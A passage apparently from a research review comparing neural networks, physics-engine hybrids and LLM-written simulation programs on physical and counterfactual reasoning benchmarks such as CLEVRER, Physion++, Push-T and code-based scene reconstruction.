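Even if the 93.3 percent result holds up on the private set, it would not show that the networks understand the events. Internò and colleagues say they do not claim that their networks represent or simulate physics. Their measures of irregularity barely depend on the direction of time, so a film of a cup falling would get similar scores played forwards or backwards. The method could help reject bad generated videos, but it would not tell a robot whether a box still on the table is about to fall.

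### Surprise in the wrong place

V-JEPA's surprise scores are averages over a whole video, so something unrelated to the violation, such as a shadow in the corner, can raise them.

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (November 2026) tests this by marking when and where each violation becomes visible. It then compares the errors inside the marked area with the errors over the whole predicted part of the video. For 150 pairs and a small V-JEPA network, the two methods disagreed on 28.7 percent:

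- Both methods picked the impossible video in 47 pairs, and neither did in 60.
- Only the error in the marked area picked it in 24 pairs.
- Only the error over the whole picture picked it in 19 pairs.

In 19 of the 66 pairs that the usual method counted as correct, the network's error at the violation itself gave the wrong answer. In another 24 pairs, the error at the violation gave the right answer but the usual method did not. The network was at an early stage of training on film from cameras worn by young children. Both methods scored slightly below chance, so their disagreement is weak evidence about better networks.

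Results from other networks are more informative. One, trained on a different collection of video from cameras worn by children, scored about 80 percent on whether objects move without jumps. Its score fell to 54 percent when only the marked area was counted, so most of its apparent skill came from elsewhere in the picture. On the same principle, the same change in scoring raised the score of a much larger V-JEPA, trained on about two million videos, from 68 to 73 percent, which strengthened the evidence for that network.

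Another check alters the videos in ways that are known to keep or break physical plausibility. A mirror image of a falling ball is still possible, but turning the video upside down makes the ball fall upwards. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, a conference abstract, reports that V-JEPA responded correctly to such changes in videos from the GRASP test set. With IntPhys videos, its surprise scores rose for the mirror images but not for the upside-down or reversed ones. Whether a network seems to understand gravity can therefore depend on the test.

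### An experiment that could settle it

FlipTest measures whether a physical fact changes the prediction, while a probe measures whether the fact is present. To choose between the two explanations, researchers would need to do both on the same network and the same boxes:

1. Train a probe to read the overhang in centimetres from a video generator's internal values, and test it on new scenes close to the tipping point.
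2. Show the generator a box with a 9 cm overhang, and change only the internal values that carry the overhang until the probe reads 11 cm.
3. Let the generator finish the video, and see whether the box falls.

If even a strong probe can't distinguish a 9 cm overhang from an 11 cm one, the network has probably lost that information. If the probe can distinguish them but the change has no effect on the video, the network encodes the overhang without using it. If the box falls, the overhang influences the prediction, and the error more likely comes from how accurately the network reads the overhang or how much weight it gives it. The random noise that Esmati and colleagues added to whole layers was too imprecise to separate these cases.

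A training experiment would matter more to engineers. Luo and colleagues suggest training on pairs with opposite outcomes but leave this to future work. If a video model trained on box and seesaw pairs could then solve new pairs with pipes and dominoes, that would be strong evidence that a single network can learn to find the deciding quantity for itself. If it improved only on boxes and seesaws, engineers would have good reason to keep a separate measuring step for scenes the training didn't cover.

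## Do hybrids answer what-if questions better?

In FlipTest, a physics engine added almost nothing once an agent had measured the scene, because a single threshold decided each outcome. An engine should help more with chains of collisions, because removing one ball from a table can change which of the others collide, and the original video doesn't show those new collisions. CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects, has been used to test such what-if questions since 2019. Hybrids now do far better on it than general-purpose VLMs that have not trained on its videos. Networks that have trained on them come much closer to the hybrids, and for a while they did better.

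### Four types of question

Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVRER*, simulated cubes, spheres and cylinders sliding into one another on a flat table, using Bullet, the same physics engine as in Galileo. They made 20,000 videos of five seconds each. The objects are all the same size, and no two in a video share the same colour, material and shape, so a question can pick out any of them by description. A program then wrote more than 300,000 questions of four types:

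- Descriptive questions ask what the video shows, such as how many metal objects are moving when it ends.
- Explanatory questions ask which objects or earlier events were responsible for a collision. If a sphere hits a cube and then a cylinder, the first collision is partly responsible for the second.
- Predictive questions ask what will happen next. The engine simulated two further seconds that the video leaves out.
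- Counterfactual questions ask which collisions would or would not happen without one of the objects.

Answering a counterfactual question takes Pearl's three steps. If the question is what would have happened without a particular object, the system has to infer speeds, masses and friction from the video, remove the object, and work out how the others would have moved.

A system gets credit for a question only if it judges every option correctly. Explanatory and counterfactual questions have up to four options, any number of which may be correct. A system that was right about 90 percent of options, with independent errors, would solve 66 percent of four-option questions and 81 percent of predictive questions, which have only two options. Guessing solves about 10 percent of counterfactual questions and 25 percent of predictive ones.

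The best network in 2019 was a version of MAC, which was built to answer questions about pictures. This version also received every object's outline and properties. It correctly answered 86.4 percent of descriptive questions but only 25.1 percent of counterfactual ones.

### NS-DR

Yi and colleagues thought the networks were missing a model of how objects move. Their own system, NS-DR, has four parts:

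1. The video parser is a network that outlines the objects in each frame and labels their colour, material and shape. It trained on 4,000 labelled frames.
2. The dynamics predictor is a second network, which treats the objects as points joined by links. It passes information along the links to predict how each object will move and which ones will collide. For a counterfactual question, it predicts the motion without the missing object.
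3. The question parser is a third network, which translates the question into a short program, for example one that takes all the collisions and keeps those involving the red cube. It learned from 1,000 example programs.
4. The program executor is ordinary Python code that runs the program on the predicted motions and collisions.

NS-DR scored 88.1 percent on descriptive questions and 42.2 percent on counterfactual ones. The counterfactual score was a large improvement on the 25.1 percent baseline, but NS-DR still got most what-if questions wrong. Yi and colleagues concluded that it needed a dynamics predictor that could forecast paths more steadily and accurately over long periods.

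That predictor is a trained network. NS-DR represents objects and logic explicitly, but its physics is learned, so its score is a poor guide to how well a physics engine could do.

### A network with no dynamics model takes the lead

A year later, *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) presented Aloe, a DeepMind system with no separate part for predicting motion. One network, which needs no labels, divides each frame into eight slots, roughly one per object, and describes each slot with 16 numbers. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, takes the slots from 25 frames and the words of the question. It can relate every slot and word to every other, and it outputs the probability that an option is true. During training, the transformer also has to fill in hidden slots, much as Causal-JEPA does.

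Aloe answered 75.6 percent of counterfactual questions correctly, outperforming NS-DR on these and the other three question types. It learned from the correct answers alone, while NS-DR needed labelled objects and example programs.

Aloe needed one of the hybrid's ideas, dividing the scene into objects, but not its written logic or separate model of motion. When the researchers replaced the object slots with features from a grid of image regions, Aloe's counterfactual score fell to 32.4 percent. Adding a learned model of motion in later work has not clearly helped. Causal-JEPA scored 68.8 percent on what-if questions by having a learned world model continue each video and then using Aloe to answer, though Nam and colleagues used different networks to find the objects.

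Ding and colleagues also found that CLEVRER's counterfactual questions are easier than they look. In about 47 percent of them, the removed object never touched another, so removing it changes nothing. Of the rest, a program could answer about 45 percent correctly by treating them as questions about the original video. A program with a perfect record of the original collisions could therefore score about 71 percent while ignoring the removal. On the questions where this shortcut fails, Aloe scored 59.8 percent. This is well above guessing, so Aloe works out some consequences of removing an object, but less reliably than its overall score suggests.

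### VRDP writes the physics down

Within a year, a different group that included Tenenbaum defended the hybrid approach in *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Their system, VRDP, uses a physics engine with written rules for friction, air resistance and collisions. It tracks the objects, converts their paths to a view from above, and looks for the physical values that reproduce those paths. Galileo searched for such values by trial and error, but VRDP's engine is differentiable, meaning that the system can calculate how a small change in any value would alter the simulated paths. It can then adjust all the values to bring the simulated paths closer to the observed ones.

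The order in which VRDP fits its physical values greatly affects its accuracy. It first uses ten videos to learn the sizes and friction values, which it treats as the same throughout CLEVRER. In each new video, it uses the frames before an object's first collision to find the object's starting position and speed. It then fits mass and bounciness, beginning with the first 40 frames and gradually adding the rest. Fitting everything at once with the same equations reduced accuracy on counterfactual questions from 84.3 percent to 49.6 percent.

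| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC with object information (2019) | 86.4% | 22.3% | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| NS-DR (2019) | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |
| Aloe (2020) | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |
| VRDP, finding objects without labels (2021) | 89.8% | 82.4% | 83.8% | 75.7% |
| VRDP, trained on labelled outlines | 91.5% | 85.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% |
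| VRDP, trained on labelled outlines and properties | 93.4% | 91.9% | 91.4% | 84.3% |

The bottom row has the highest counterfactual score in the table, but that version had far more help than Aloe. The fairest comparison is the version that finds objects without labels. It ties with Aloe on counterfactual questions and scores lower on the other three types. Even this version had 1,000 example programs for its question parser.

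The physics engine has a clearer advantage when a question involves an unfamiliar kind of change. CLEVRER's counterfactual questions are about removing objects, so Ding and colleagues wrote some about making an object heavier and gave each system 25 videos to learn the concept from. VRDP could multiply the object's mass by five and run the scene again. It answered 75.6 percent of these questions correctly, against 26.7 percent for Aloe. A robot will often face changes that its training data never included, so this result matters more for safety than a lead of a few points on the standard questions.

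VRDP also did well on videos of real billiards games, where it correctly answered 80.6 percent of questions about upcoming collisions, compared with 72.2 percent for the best of five learned models of motion. But if an object never collides with anything in a video, its motion gives no information about its mass, so VRDP has to use a default value. That can make a what-if answer wrong, because removing one object may let another hit the object of unknown mass.

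### PhysMind: a hybrid that needs no training

The systems in the table all trained on CLEVRER. In August 2026, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMind*, described a hybrid that did not. It combines existing networks with a VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, and builds one simulated scene per video:

1. SAM 3 outlines every visible object and follows it through the video. The VLM labels each one's colour, material and shape.
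2. Other networks estimate the camera's properties and the distance to each point in the picture. From these, another network builds a mesh for each object, which is a three-dimensional surface made of small flat pieces. PhysMind replaces the meshes of regular objects with exact cubes, spheres and cylinders.
3. A pose tracker finds each object's position and orientation in every frame, working both forwards and backwards through the video. A correction step then makes the objects agree about which way is up and keeps them in contact with the table.
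4. PhysMind fits starting speeds, friction, bounciness and the ratios between the objects' masses, so that the simulated paths match the tracked ones.
5. Only now does the question come in. The VLM decides whether to inspect the recorded motion, let the scene run on, or remove an object and run the scene again from the start. It answers from the resulting list of paths and collisions.

Between collisions, PhysMind calculates the motion with exact formulas, in which friction slows an object at a constant rate until it stops. A collision changes the speeds instantly. The size of the push between the objects is

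*J* = −(1 + *e*) (**v**₁ − **v**₂) · **n** / (1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂)

where **v**₁ and **v**₂ are the velocities just before contact, **n** is the direction of contact, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, and *e* is the bounciness, from 0 for no rebound to 1 for a perfect one. The first object's velocity changes by *J*/*m*₁ along **n**, and the second's by *J*/*m*₂ in the opposite direction.

Suppose a ball moving at 2 metres per second hits a resting ball head-on, with *e* = 0.5. If the masses are equal, the first ball slows to 0.5 metres per second and the second moves off at 1.5. If the second ball is three times as heavy, the first bounces back at 0.25 and the second moves off at 0.75. The ratio of the masses can therefore be calculated from the speeds after a collision but, as in Galileo's videos, the masses themselves cannot. If no chain of contacts links two objects in the video, PhysMind can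 only estimate their mass ratio from their appearance.

### How it compares with VLMs

Much the same team at Tsinghua University followed PhysMind in September with a more flexible hybrid. *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests it on the same questions. Neither hybrid was trained on CLEVRER, and both use Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the share of questions on which a system judged every option correctly.

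| System | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 7.19% | 25.40% | 9.75% | 11.26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 50.32% | 42.71% | 16.63% | 34.32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.21% | 85.71% | 51.33% | 67.24% |
| PhysMind | 76.97% | 66.96% | 70.58% | 72.55% |
| Asking the World | 83.87% | 88.60% | 75.16% | 80.82% |

These scores come from 1,000 of CLEVRER's 5,000 validation videos and leave out descriptive questions, so small differences from the scores of Aloe and VRDP aren't meaningful. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also slightly uneven, because GPT-5.5 saw eight still frames from each video while Gemini 3 Flash received the whole clip. Neither study tested a newer OpenAI model than GPT-5.5, and the gap to its successors could be smaller.

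Still, the same VLM went from 16.63 to 70.58 percent on counterfactual questions when it could build and run a scene, a gain far too large to attribute to the test. PhysMind was weaker on prediction, where it trailed GPT-5.5 by almost 19 points. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can often answer a prediction question by extending motion already visible in the video, whereas a counterfactual question requires it to work out collisions that never happened. For prediction, a rough sense of where things are heading may be more useful than a simulation with small errors.

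### What running the scene contributed

To separate the effect of the simulation from that of the measurements, the researchers gave the VLM the tracked paths but did not let it run the simulation. On 100 of the videos, its counterfactual score fell from 71.89 to 16.22 percent, while its predictive score rose slightly from 60.00 to 61.43 percent.

The fall in score is evidence that simulating the scene helps, but it overstates the need for counterfactual reasoning. If these videos resemble the rest of CLEVRER, a system could ignore the hypothetical removal of an object, report the original collisions correctly and score about 71 percent. The VLM apparently couldn't turn a table of positions into a reliable list of collisions. Part of the engine's benefit may therefore come just from recording which objects touched and when.

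By the same calculation, PhysMind's 70.58 percent is no higher than the score a perfect observer would get by ignoring the question's "if". PhysMind is not a perfect observer, so it may well handle removals correctly and lose points elsewhere. A separate score for the questions in which the removal matters, like the one for Aloe, would show whether it does.

Yang and colleagues also traced each of PhysMind's 117 errors on the 100 videos to the earliest visible fault that could explain it:

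- In 37 cases, the system had misread an object's outline or pose.
- In 33, it had fitted the observed motion wrongly, for instance by putting a collision at the wrong time.
- In 23, small errors in the paths had grown until objects met or missed each other wrongly.
- In 15, an object was visible too briefly or too close to the edge of the picture.
- The other 9 had various causes.

92 percent of the errors arose while PhysMind was building the scene. This count favours the early stages because it includes only the earliest fault in each case. But the pattern agrees with VRDP's results, where better fitting raised the score by 35 points without changing the laws.

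### Physion++: the same hybrid near chance

Physion++, a test set from 2023, seems well suited to hybrids. In one kind of scene, a rolling ball hits an object, and the collision shows how heavy the object is. A curtain then hides the scene while the objects move to new positions. The system must use what it learned about the mass to predict whether a red object will touch a yellow one. Other scenes depend on friction or bounciness.

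The hybrid PhysMind answered 59.64 percent of 384 trials correctly, compared with 58.07 percent for GPT-5.5, a difference of six trials. Random guessing scored 48.96 percent. PhysMind did best, at about 64 percent, when two objects collided and the answer depended on mass or friction. When an object slid along a platform and friction determined how far it went, PhysMind scored slightly lower than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

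A stricter score pairs trials that start the final phase from the same positions but have different outcomes because the hidden property differs. PhysMind got both trials right in 27 percent of pairs, compared with 23 percent for guessing. Its success on CLEVRER, which has simple shapes on a flat table, did not extend to ramps, walls and falling objects. The equations may still generalise well to new scenes, as written physics is supposed to, but they need measurements that this system could not supply.

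### Asking the World: choosing the physics to suit the scene

PhysMind always builds its scene the same way. In Asking the World, an agent uses the video and the questions to decide which objects matter and whether each is rigid, soft, cloth, rope or fluid. It then fits the physical values and compares the simulation with the video. If an object it modeled as rigid visibly bends, it can switch to a soft-body model and fit again. Once the agent accepts a scene, it keeps that version fixed and tests changes on copies.

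The fitting works like LeWorldModel's search for a plan, but it tries sets of physical values and scores each by how closely the simulated paths match the video. Zeng and colleagues measured how much this step matters by varying the search method and the simulator on 100 CLEVRER videos. Warp and MuJoCo are existing simulation tools. The error is the median distance between simulated and tracked paths.

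| Simulator and search method | Error in the paths | Counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Warp, default values | 29.2 cm | 1.08% |
| Warp, random search | 3.5 cm | 27.03% |
| PhysMind's formulas, full search | 5.9 cm | 33.51% |
| MuJoCo, full search | 1.6 cm | 71.89% |
| Warp, full search | 0.8 cm | 75.14% |

With default values, a working physics engine did worse than guessing on what-if questions but answered 97 percent of predictive questions correctly. The predictive questions evidently need little more than the objects' latest positions and speeds, so a good predictive score on CLEVRER is weak evidence that a system has the physics right.

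Simulating in small time steps probably does not reduce accuracy by itself. Warp and MuJoCo both advance in steps, and in the table they easily beat the exact formulas. In PhysMind, overall accuracy fell from 73.10 to 30.80 percent when Yang and colleagues replaced their exact formulas with a simulation that advances in small time steps, but the drop probably came from the difficulty of fitting values through a long chain of steps.

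The hybrid's lead shrinks on materials other than rigid objects, and its pattern across question types reverses. On ContPhy, a set of 600 simulated videos of fluids, ropes, cloth and soft balls, Asking the World scored 70.56 percent overall and GPT-5.5 scored 67.03 percent. The hybrid was 11 points ahead on prediction but scored 63.03 percent on what-if questions, against 69.49 percent for GPT-5.5. Whether a hybrid does better on what-if questions therefore depends on how well its engine can simulate the material.

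Zeng and colleagues also filmed 60 real scenes and asked one question about each. Twenty were billiards scenes with what-if questions, such as what would happen without one of the balls. Asking the World got 17 of these right, GPT-5.5 got 7 and Gemini 3 Flash alone got 4. This is the best evidence so far that a hybrid can answer what-if questions about real video. The other 40 questions were predictions, and the hybrid's lead on them was small. It got 14 of 20 right for bouncing balls, against 12 for Gemini 3 Flash, and 12 of 20 for toy cars, against 10 for GPT-5.5.

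Nobody can film how a billiards shot would have gone without one of the balls, so people judged the correct answers from several camera angles. The researchers kept only questions that could be answered with high confidence, which probably left out the finely balanced shots, where small errors matter most. Zeng and colleagues warn against using the system where safety is at stake without independent checks.

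### Other ways to get the same answers

VLMs can also catch up by training on the task. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) trained small VLMs on CLEVRER, and one that answered without writing out its reasoning got 90.6 percent of single judgements right. Asking the World got 91.28 percent of single options right. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions and only the first included descriptive ones, but it suggests that the hybrids' large lead is over networks that weren't trained on the task.

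A network can also simulate a changed scene without hand-written physics rules. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, October 2026) uses a video generator as the simulator. For a what-if question, an image generator edits the opening of the video, the video generator continues it, and a VLM reads the answer from the result. On what-if questions about fluid in an hourglass, this method scored 10 points higher than reasoning in words with Gemini 3 Pro, and 17 points higher with a much smaller VLM. Reasoning in words did better on questions about physical properties, by as much as 27 points for bouncing balls.

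Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose between the two methods. With Gemini 3 Pro, it sent 48 percent of what-if questions to the simulator but only 28 percent of property questions, although nobody had told it each question's type. Their results support simulating the changed scene, whether or not people wrote the simulator's physics. But a few edited frames can't show everything the original video revealed about an object's mass or friction. A physics engine fitted to the whole video keeps those values when it runs the changed scene, as Pearl's first step requires.

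## What happens when perception or the written model is wrong?

A physics engine calculates what will happen in whatever scene it receives, even if the perception system got that scene wrong. An error in measuring how far a box overhangs an edge can therefore make the prediction wrong for the real box, even when the engine's physics is correct. Critics of hybrids also object that someone has to write the causal model, and that nobody will write one by hand for every kitchen and warehouse.

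A wrong prediction can come from three different faults, and each needs its own repair:

- The scene state is wrong. The box hangs 11 cm over the edge and the camera reads 9. A better measurement fixes this.
- A constant is wrong. The model has a term for friction, but its value is too high. Watching a few more objects slide can correct it.
- The law is wrong. The model lets boxes slide but has no equation for tipping, so no measurement and no choice of constants will make the box fall. Someone has to rewrite it.

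Most of PhysMind's errors on CLEVRER arose while it was building the scene, which suggests that the states and constants were wrong. The result is weak evidence about errors in the laws, because PhysMind's engineers had written the laws for exactly that kind of scene.

### A small error after two collisions

Suppose four equal balls, A to D, each 6 cm across, stand in a straight line with their centres 30 cm apart. A rolls towards B, 1 mm to one side of the line. The camera puts A exactly on the line, so the engine predicts that A will hit B head-on, B will hit C head-on, and C will hit D head-on.

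If we ignore friction between the balls, a struck ball leaves along the line that joins the two centres at the moment of contact. The angle between its path and that of the ball that hit it is given by

sin(angle) = sideways miss / 6 cm

If A starts 1 mm off the line, B leaves at about 1 degree to that line, and its path passes 5 mm from the centre of C. C then leaves at 4.8 degrees to B's path, or 3.8 degrees to the other side of the original line, and its path passes 20 mm from the centre of D. Two collisions have made the error 20 times as large. If A had started 4 mm off, C would pass 80 mm from D's centre and miss it, even though every law in the engine was right.

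How much the error grows depends on the distance between centres. At 12 cm, the same 1 mm error would grow to only 2 mm after both collisions. A robot can also correct its estimate by measuring again after each collision, though this doesn't help if damage has already occurred.

The error grows because of how balls collide, so a network that predicts the same shot from pixels needs to locate ball A just as precisely as a hybrid does. The problem specific to the hybrid is that running its engine once from a single best guess doesn't show that a small error in the guess could change the answer.

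### Letting a language model write the laws

In 2026 several groups tried to solve the problem of authorship by having coding agents write the model. The most thorough test of the idea is by Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*. They used the four simulated tasks on which Maes and colleagues had tested LeWorldModel: moving between two rooms, reaching with a two-part arm, moving a cube, and Push-T. Their system works from a few dozen recorded runs of each task:

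1. It turns every image into a scene graph, a text that lists the objects, their positions and angles, and relations such as which ones are nearly touching.
2. A language model receives some examples and writes six programs in one go. Each program calculates the next state from the current state and an action. The six must differ in the kind of law they propose, and each may leave up to 12 constants open.
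3. An optimiser sets the constants so that each program's predictions match the recordings as closely as possible.
4. The system runs the fitted programs on recordings it has kept aside and selects the one with the smallest error over five steps.
5. A planner tries out action sequences in the selected program and carries out the best.

The language model writes the laws, and the optimiser fits the numbers in them. If all six programs still predict badly after fitting, and the states are right, the laws must be wrong.

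The two-part arm shows why this matters. Its scene state lists two joint angles, *a* and *b*, and the position of the fingertip. In reality the angles determine the position. If the two parts have lengths *l*₁ and *l*₂, then, measured from the shoulder,

*x* = *l*₁ cos *a* + *l*₂ cos(*a* + *b*)
*y* = *l*₁ sin *a* + *l*₂ sin(*a* + *b*)

Bai and Xiong ran six earlier methods for writing such programs, each with three language models. None of the programs that loaded contained a sine or a cosine. They treated the fingertip as a free point that the action pushes directly. Turning the shoulder anticlockwise moves the fingertip up when the arm points right and down when it points left. A program that multiplies the action by a fixed number has to use the same number in both cases, and the best compromise is close to zero. One of VisualPatchWorld's own six candidates had this form, and after fitting,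 its predicted fingertip stood still while the real one swept through an arc.

With the language model Qwen3.5, the earlier methods succeeded in at most 50 percent of the reaching trials. VisualPatchWorld proposed the correct equations in every run, fitted both lengths to within 3 percent of the true 12 cm, and succeeded in at least 84 percent of trials. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because Bai and Xiong rebuilt the older methods without features such as live exploration.

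Choosing among six candidates doesn't help if the right law isn't among them. Another language model, Qwen3-Coder, never proposed the joint equations, and its success rate was 16.4 percent, the same as that of a program that always predicts that nothing will move. The researchers then had it write a general list of 24 textbook mechanisms, without showing it any task, and added the list to its instructions. Its success rate rose to 84.4 percent. The model could evidently write the law, but a handful of recorded steps had not been enough to prompt it to do so.

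### From 12.8 to 92.3 percent

Push-T is harder because the program has to predict how a T-shaped block slides and turns when pushed. Programs that Qwen3.5 wrote in response to a single request succeeded in an average of 12.8 percent of trials over three runs. Even this figure overstates how well they worked, because in 32 percent of the starting positions the block was already close enough to its goal.

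Bai and Xiong therefore added a revision stage. The language model first writes a contact solver, a routine that calculates the effect of a push, and repairs it until it passes tests on made-up scenes. The tests check, for example, that objects don't overlap and that an off-centre push turns the object in the right direction. Another program works out the block's shape from where the pusher was whenever the block moved. The language model then revises its program over four rounds, and the system keeps the version that predicts best.

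| Program used for planning | Success on Push-T |
|---|---|
| Single request, no revision | 12.8% |
| Revised, with a solver that passes 7 of 9 tests | 53.1% |
| Revised, with a solver that passes all 9 | 83.1% |
| The same, plus fitted equations for the pusher's own motion | 92.3% |
| Program written by a person | 96.4% |
| The true simulator | 96.8% |

These figures don't include perception errors, because the programs read the block's position directly from the simulator. They also depend on the language model. Of the three models, only Qwen3.5 had a solver that passed all nine tests. With the other two, revision reached 51.2 and 59.6 percent.

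Bai and Xiong's claim that the system uses no physics written by people is true of the final code, but people still supplied physical knowledge in the form of tests. The researchers chose the tests, and after studying why Push-T still failed, they found that two were missing. One of the two catches solvers that turn an object about the wrong point. Someone has to know what to test for, though this is less work than writing a simulator, and the tests apply to any rigid object.

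### From images alone

The fairest comparison with a learned network uses a version that never reads the simulator's state, either to fit the programs or to plan. The results for this version come from one run with Qwen3.5. The results for LeWorldModel come from its developers, who used a different planner.

| Task | Written program, from images | LeWorldModel | Program that predicts no change |
|---|---|---|---|
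| Two rooms | 94.8% | 87% | 5.2% |
| Two-part arm | 100.0% | 86% | 16.4% |
| Cube | 80.0% | 74% | 69.2% |
| Push-T | 75.6% | 96% | 0.0% |
| Average | 87.6% | 85.8% | 22.7% |

The last column makes the cube result look much less impressive. The planner for the written programs starts with a ready-made move towards the goal, and that move alone succeeds 69 percent of the time. Excluding the cube task, the averages are practically tied at 90.1 and 89.7 percent. The written program is clearly worse at Push-T, the task with the most contact. So an agent's program can match a small learned network on simple simulated scenes, and people can read it, but there is no sign yet that it plans better.

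A separate experiment kept the programs fixed and varied only the perception. One set of revised programs averaged 91.2 percent with true states, but 70.9 percent with an early version of the image processing. That version had the arm's elbow bending the wrong way in 77 percent of frames and assumed that the cube was always at the same height. Correcting these two mistakes raised the average to 89.9 percent. This is good evidence that people can find and repair a hybrid's faults one at a time.

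### Faults that a good fit hides

Repair isn't always this simple, because fitted constants can hide a wrong law. In some earlier Push-T runs, the programs had the wrong equations for the pusher's motion, and the optimiser compensated by distorting the other constants. The friction coefficient ranged from 0.9 to −0.13, although friction can't be negative, and the block's mass shrank almost to nothing. These programs still succeeded in 80 percent of trials on average. When the researchers put in the correct equations for the pusher, success fell to 52 percent, because the distorted constants had been offsetting an error that was no longer there.

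Testing a program on held-out recordings doesn't reveal a missing law if the recordings never exercise it. The arm's elbow can't bend beyond about 160 degrees, and one program included a limit close to this. When the researchers removed the limit, the success rate fell to 82.8 percent, but the error on the test recordings barely changed because the arm rarely reached the limit in them.

In the two-room task, only 21 of the 892 recorded steps touch the wall. Of 48 candidate programs, 43 let the agent pass through the wall on every push, and revision didn't fix this. The selected programs still succeeded in about 94 percent of trials. A program can therefore have a high success rate and a small prediction error while still planning routes through walls, which would matter a great deal in a warehouse.

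### Real scenes, liquids and soft objects

All these tasks are simulated and involve a few rigid objects. In two newer benchmarks, agents recreate more varied scenes by writing programs for the 3D graphics software Blender. The scenes come mostly from real film in one benchmark and partly from it in the other.

*4DCodeBench* (Shen, Kovačič and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 100 real and 100 simulated videos, with rigid objects, soft solids, cloth, ropes, grains and liquids. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort, scored 0.91 out of 1 for appearance and shape but 0.67 for motion. On some measures, models scored clearly lower on cloth and rope than on other materials. They scored a little lower on the three-dimensional motion of liquids and grains, though this pattern was not consistent across models.

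Across all models, 67 percent of the agents' solutions used formulas to produce the motion, and another 3 percent set positions by hand at chosen moments. Only 29 percent ran a simulation. A formula that traces the path of a falling cup can reproduce the video very well, but a robot can't use it to work out what would have happened if the cup had stood further in. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test changed conditions and that prescribed paths can score highly.

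*PhysCodeGym* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap by requiring that forces and contacts produce the motion. Its 156 videos include pouring, splashing, cloth and flags. GPT-6 Astra again did best, scoring 0.805 for reproducing the right events, 0.768 for obeying physical requirements and 0.324 for motion. The motion score measures whether movement occurs in the same parts of the picture for the same length of time, so slight differences in timing or camera angle lower it. For one clip of two pendulums, the reconstruction with the highest motion score among the six tested got zero for events.

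For some scenes, Shao and colleagues also changed the conditions and ran the program again. GPT-6 Astra's reconstruction of a billiards table had passed every ordinary check. But when they sent the cue ball towards the edge, it rolled off the table and hung in mid-air for the remaining four seconds, because the program's supporting surface had no end. In another reconstruction, a rolling piece of wood went straight through a dish that it had avoided in the original motion. They chose these cases as illustrations and give no failure rate, but the missing edge matters because whether a box falls off a table depends on where the table ends.

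*MPMWorlds* compares written programs with generated video on liquids, sand, snow and elastic objects in two dimensions. Kovačič and Ellis (2026), in *MPMWorlds*, trained a small VLM to write simulation code and a video model to continue the film directly. Each saw about 2.5 seconds and had to predict the rest of a 10-second clip. They scored how well the predicted objects overlapped the real ones, where 1 is perfect:

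| Information supplied | Written code | Video model |
|---|---|---|
| Film and full description of the scene | 0.512 | 0.611 |
| Film and description without materials | 0.476 | 0.594 |
| Film and description without positions | 0.391 | 0.606 |
| Film only | 0.316 | 0.578 |

The written code's performance fell far more when it had to find positions than when it had to identify materials. Material information mattered little for liquids but a good deal for sand, snow and elastic objects. The video model placed objects more accurately, but they tended to fade or vanish. When both were given only film, sudden unnatural changes appeared in 71 percent of the video model's videos and 28 percent of the code's. Both results fit using a neural network to read the scene and a program to simulate it. But the VLM had only 7 billion parameters, so the code's poor reading of positions is weak evidence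 about current agents.

A robot needs a reconstructed world in which it can practise a task. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild scenes of people and robots handling objects, and program a simulated robot to repeat the task. Claude Fable 5.1, the best agent, succeeded in 25.5 percent of cases, compared with 58.8 percent when people helped. GPT-6 Astra's average error in object size was 1.6 cm, smaller than Claude Fable's 2.8 cm, yet it succeeded in only 10.7 percent of cases. Some of these failures may come from faults in the robot's program rather than in the reconstructed world. Still, how accurate a scene looks is evidently a poor guide to whether the task works in it.

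### Passing the doubt forward

A hybrid can allow for measurement error by running its model many times with slightly different measurements, as in the block-tower experiments. In the four-ball example, if the camera's sideways error is typically 2 mm, C misses D in about 14 of 100 runs. A robot that must not miss can then measure again or choose an easier shot.

This requires knowing how uncertain each number is, but a fitting program returns a value for every constant, even those the video doesn't determine. In *SceneRuler* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a VLM writes which objects are present and which laws govern them, a fit supplies the sizes and speeds, and the system marks each number as determined or undetermined. Sizes can be undetermined, for example, because a small scene close to the camera can look the same on video as a large one further away. To fix the scale, someone has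 to state a known size, speed or distance, or the scene has to contain a falling object, whose acceleration is known. A ball that drops from rest for 0.4 seconds falls 78 cm, so if it crosses 200 pixels, each pixel at that distance covers about 4 mm.

SceneRuler answered 158 questions about sizes, speeds and accelerations with an average accuracy score of 0.709, against 0.624 for Gemini-4-Carbon, the best rival. This doesn't show how much the reconstruction contributed, because SceneRuler used a different VLM, GPT-6.1, and the main results give no score for that model answering alone. The requested quantity was marked as determined by the scene for only 47 of the 158 questions. The final answers to those questions scored 0.781, compared with 0.679 for the rest, so the marks help identify better answers. But a robot that acted only on determined quantities would have to decline to act in 70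 percent of these cases.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) carries uncertainty from perception into planning. A neural network estimates the probability of each fact about a simulated tabletop, such as "the cup is on the book". The planner treats a fact as true if its probability is above 0.7 and as false if it is below 0.3. If a fact in between matters to the plan, the robot moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, then looks again.

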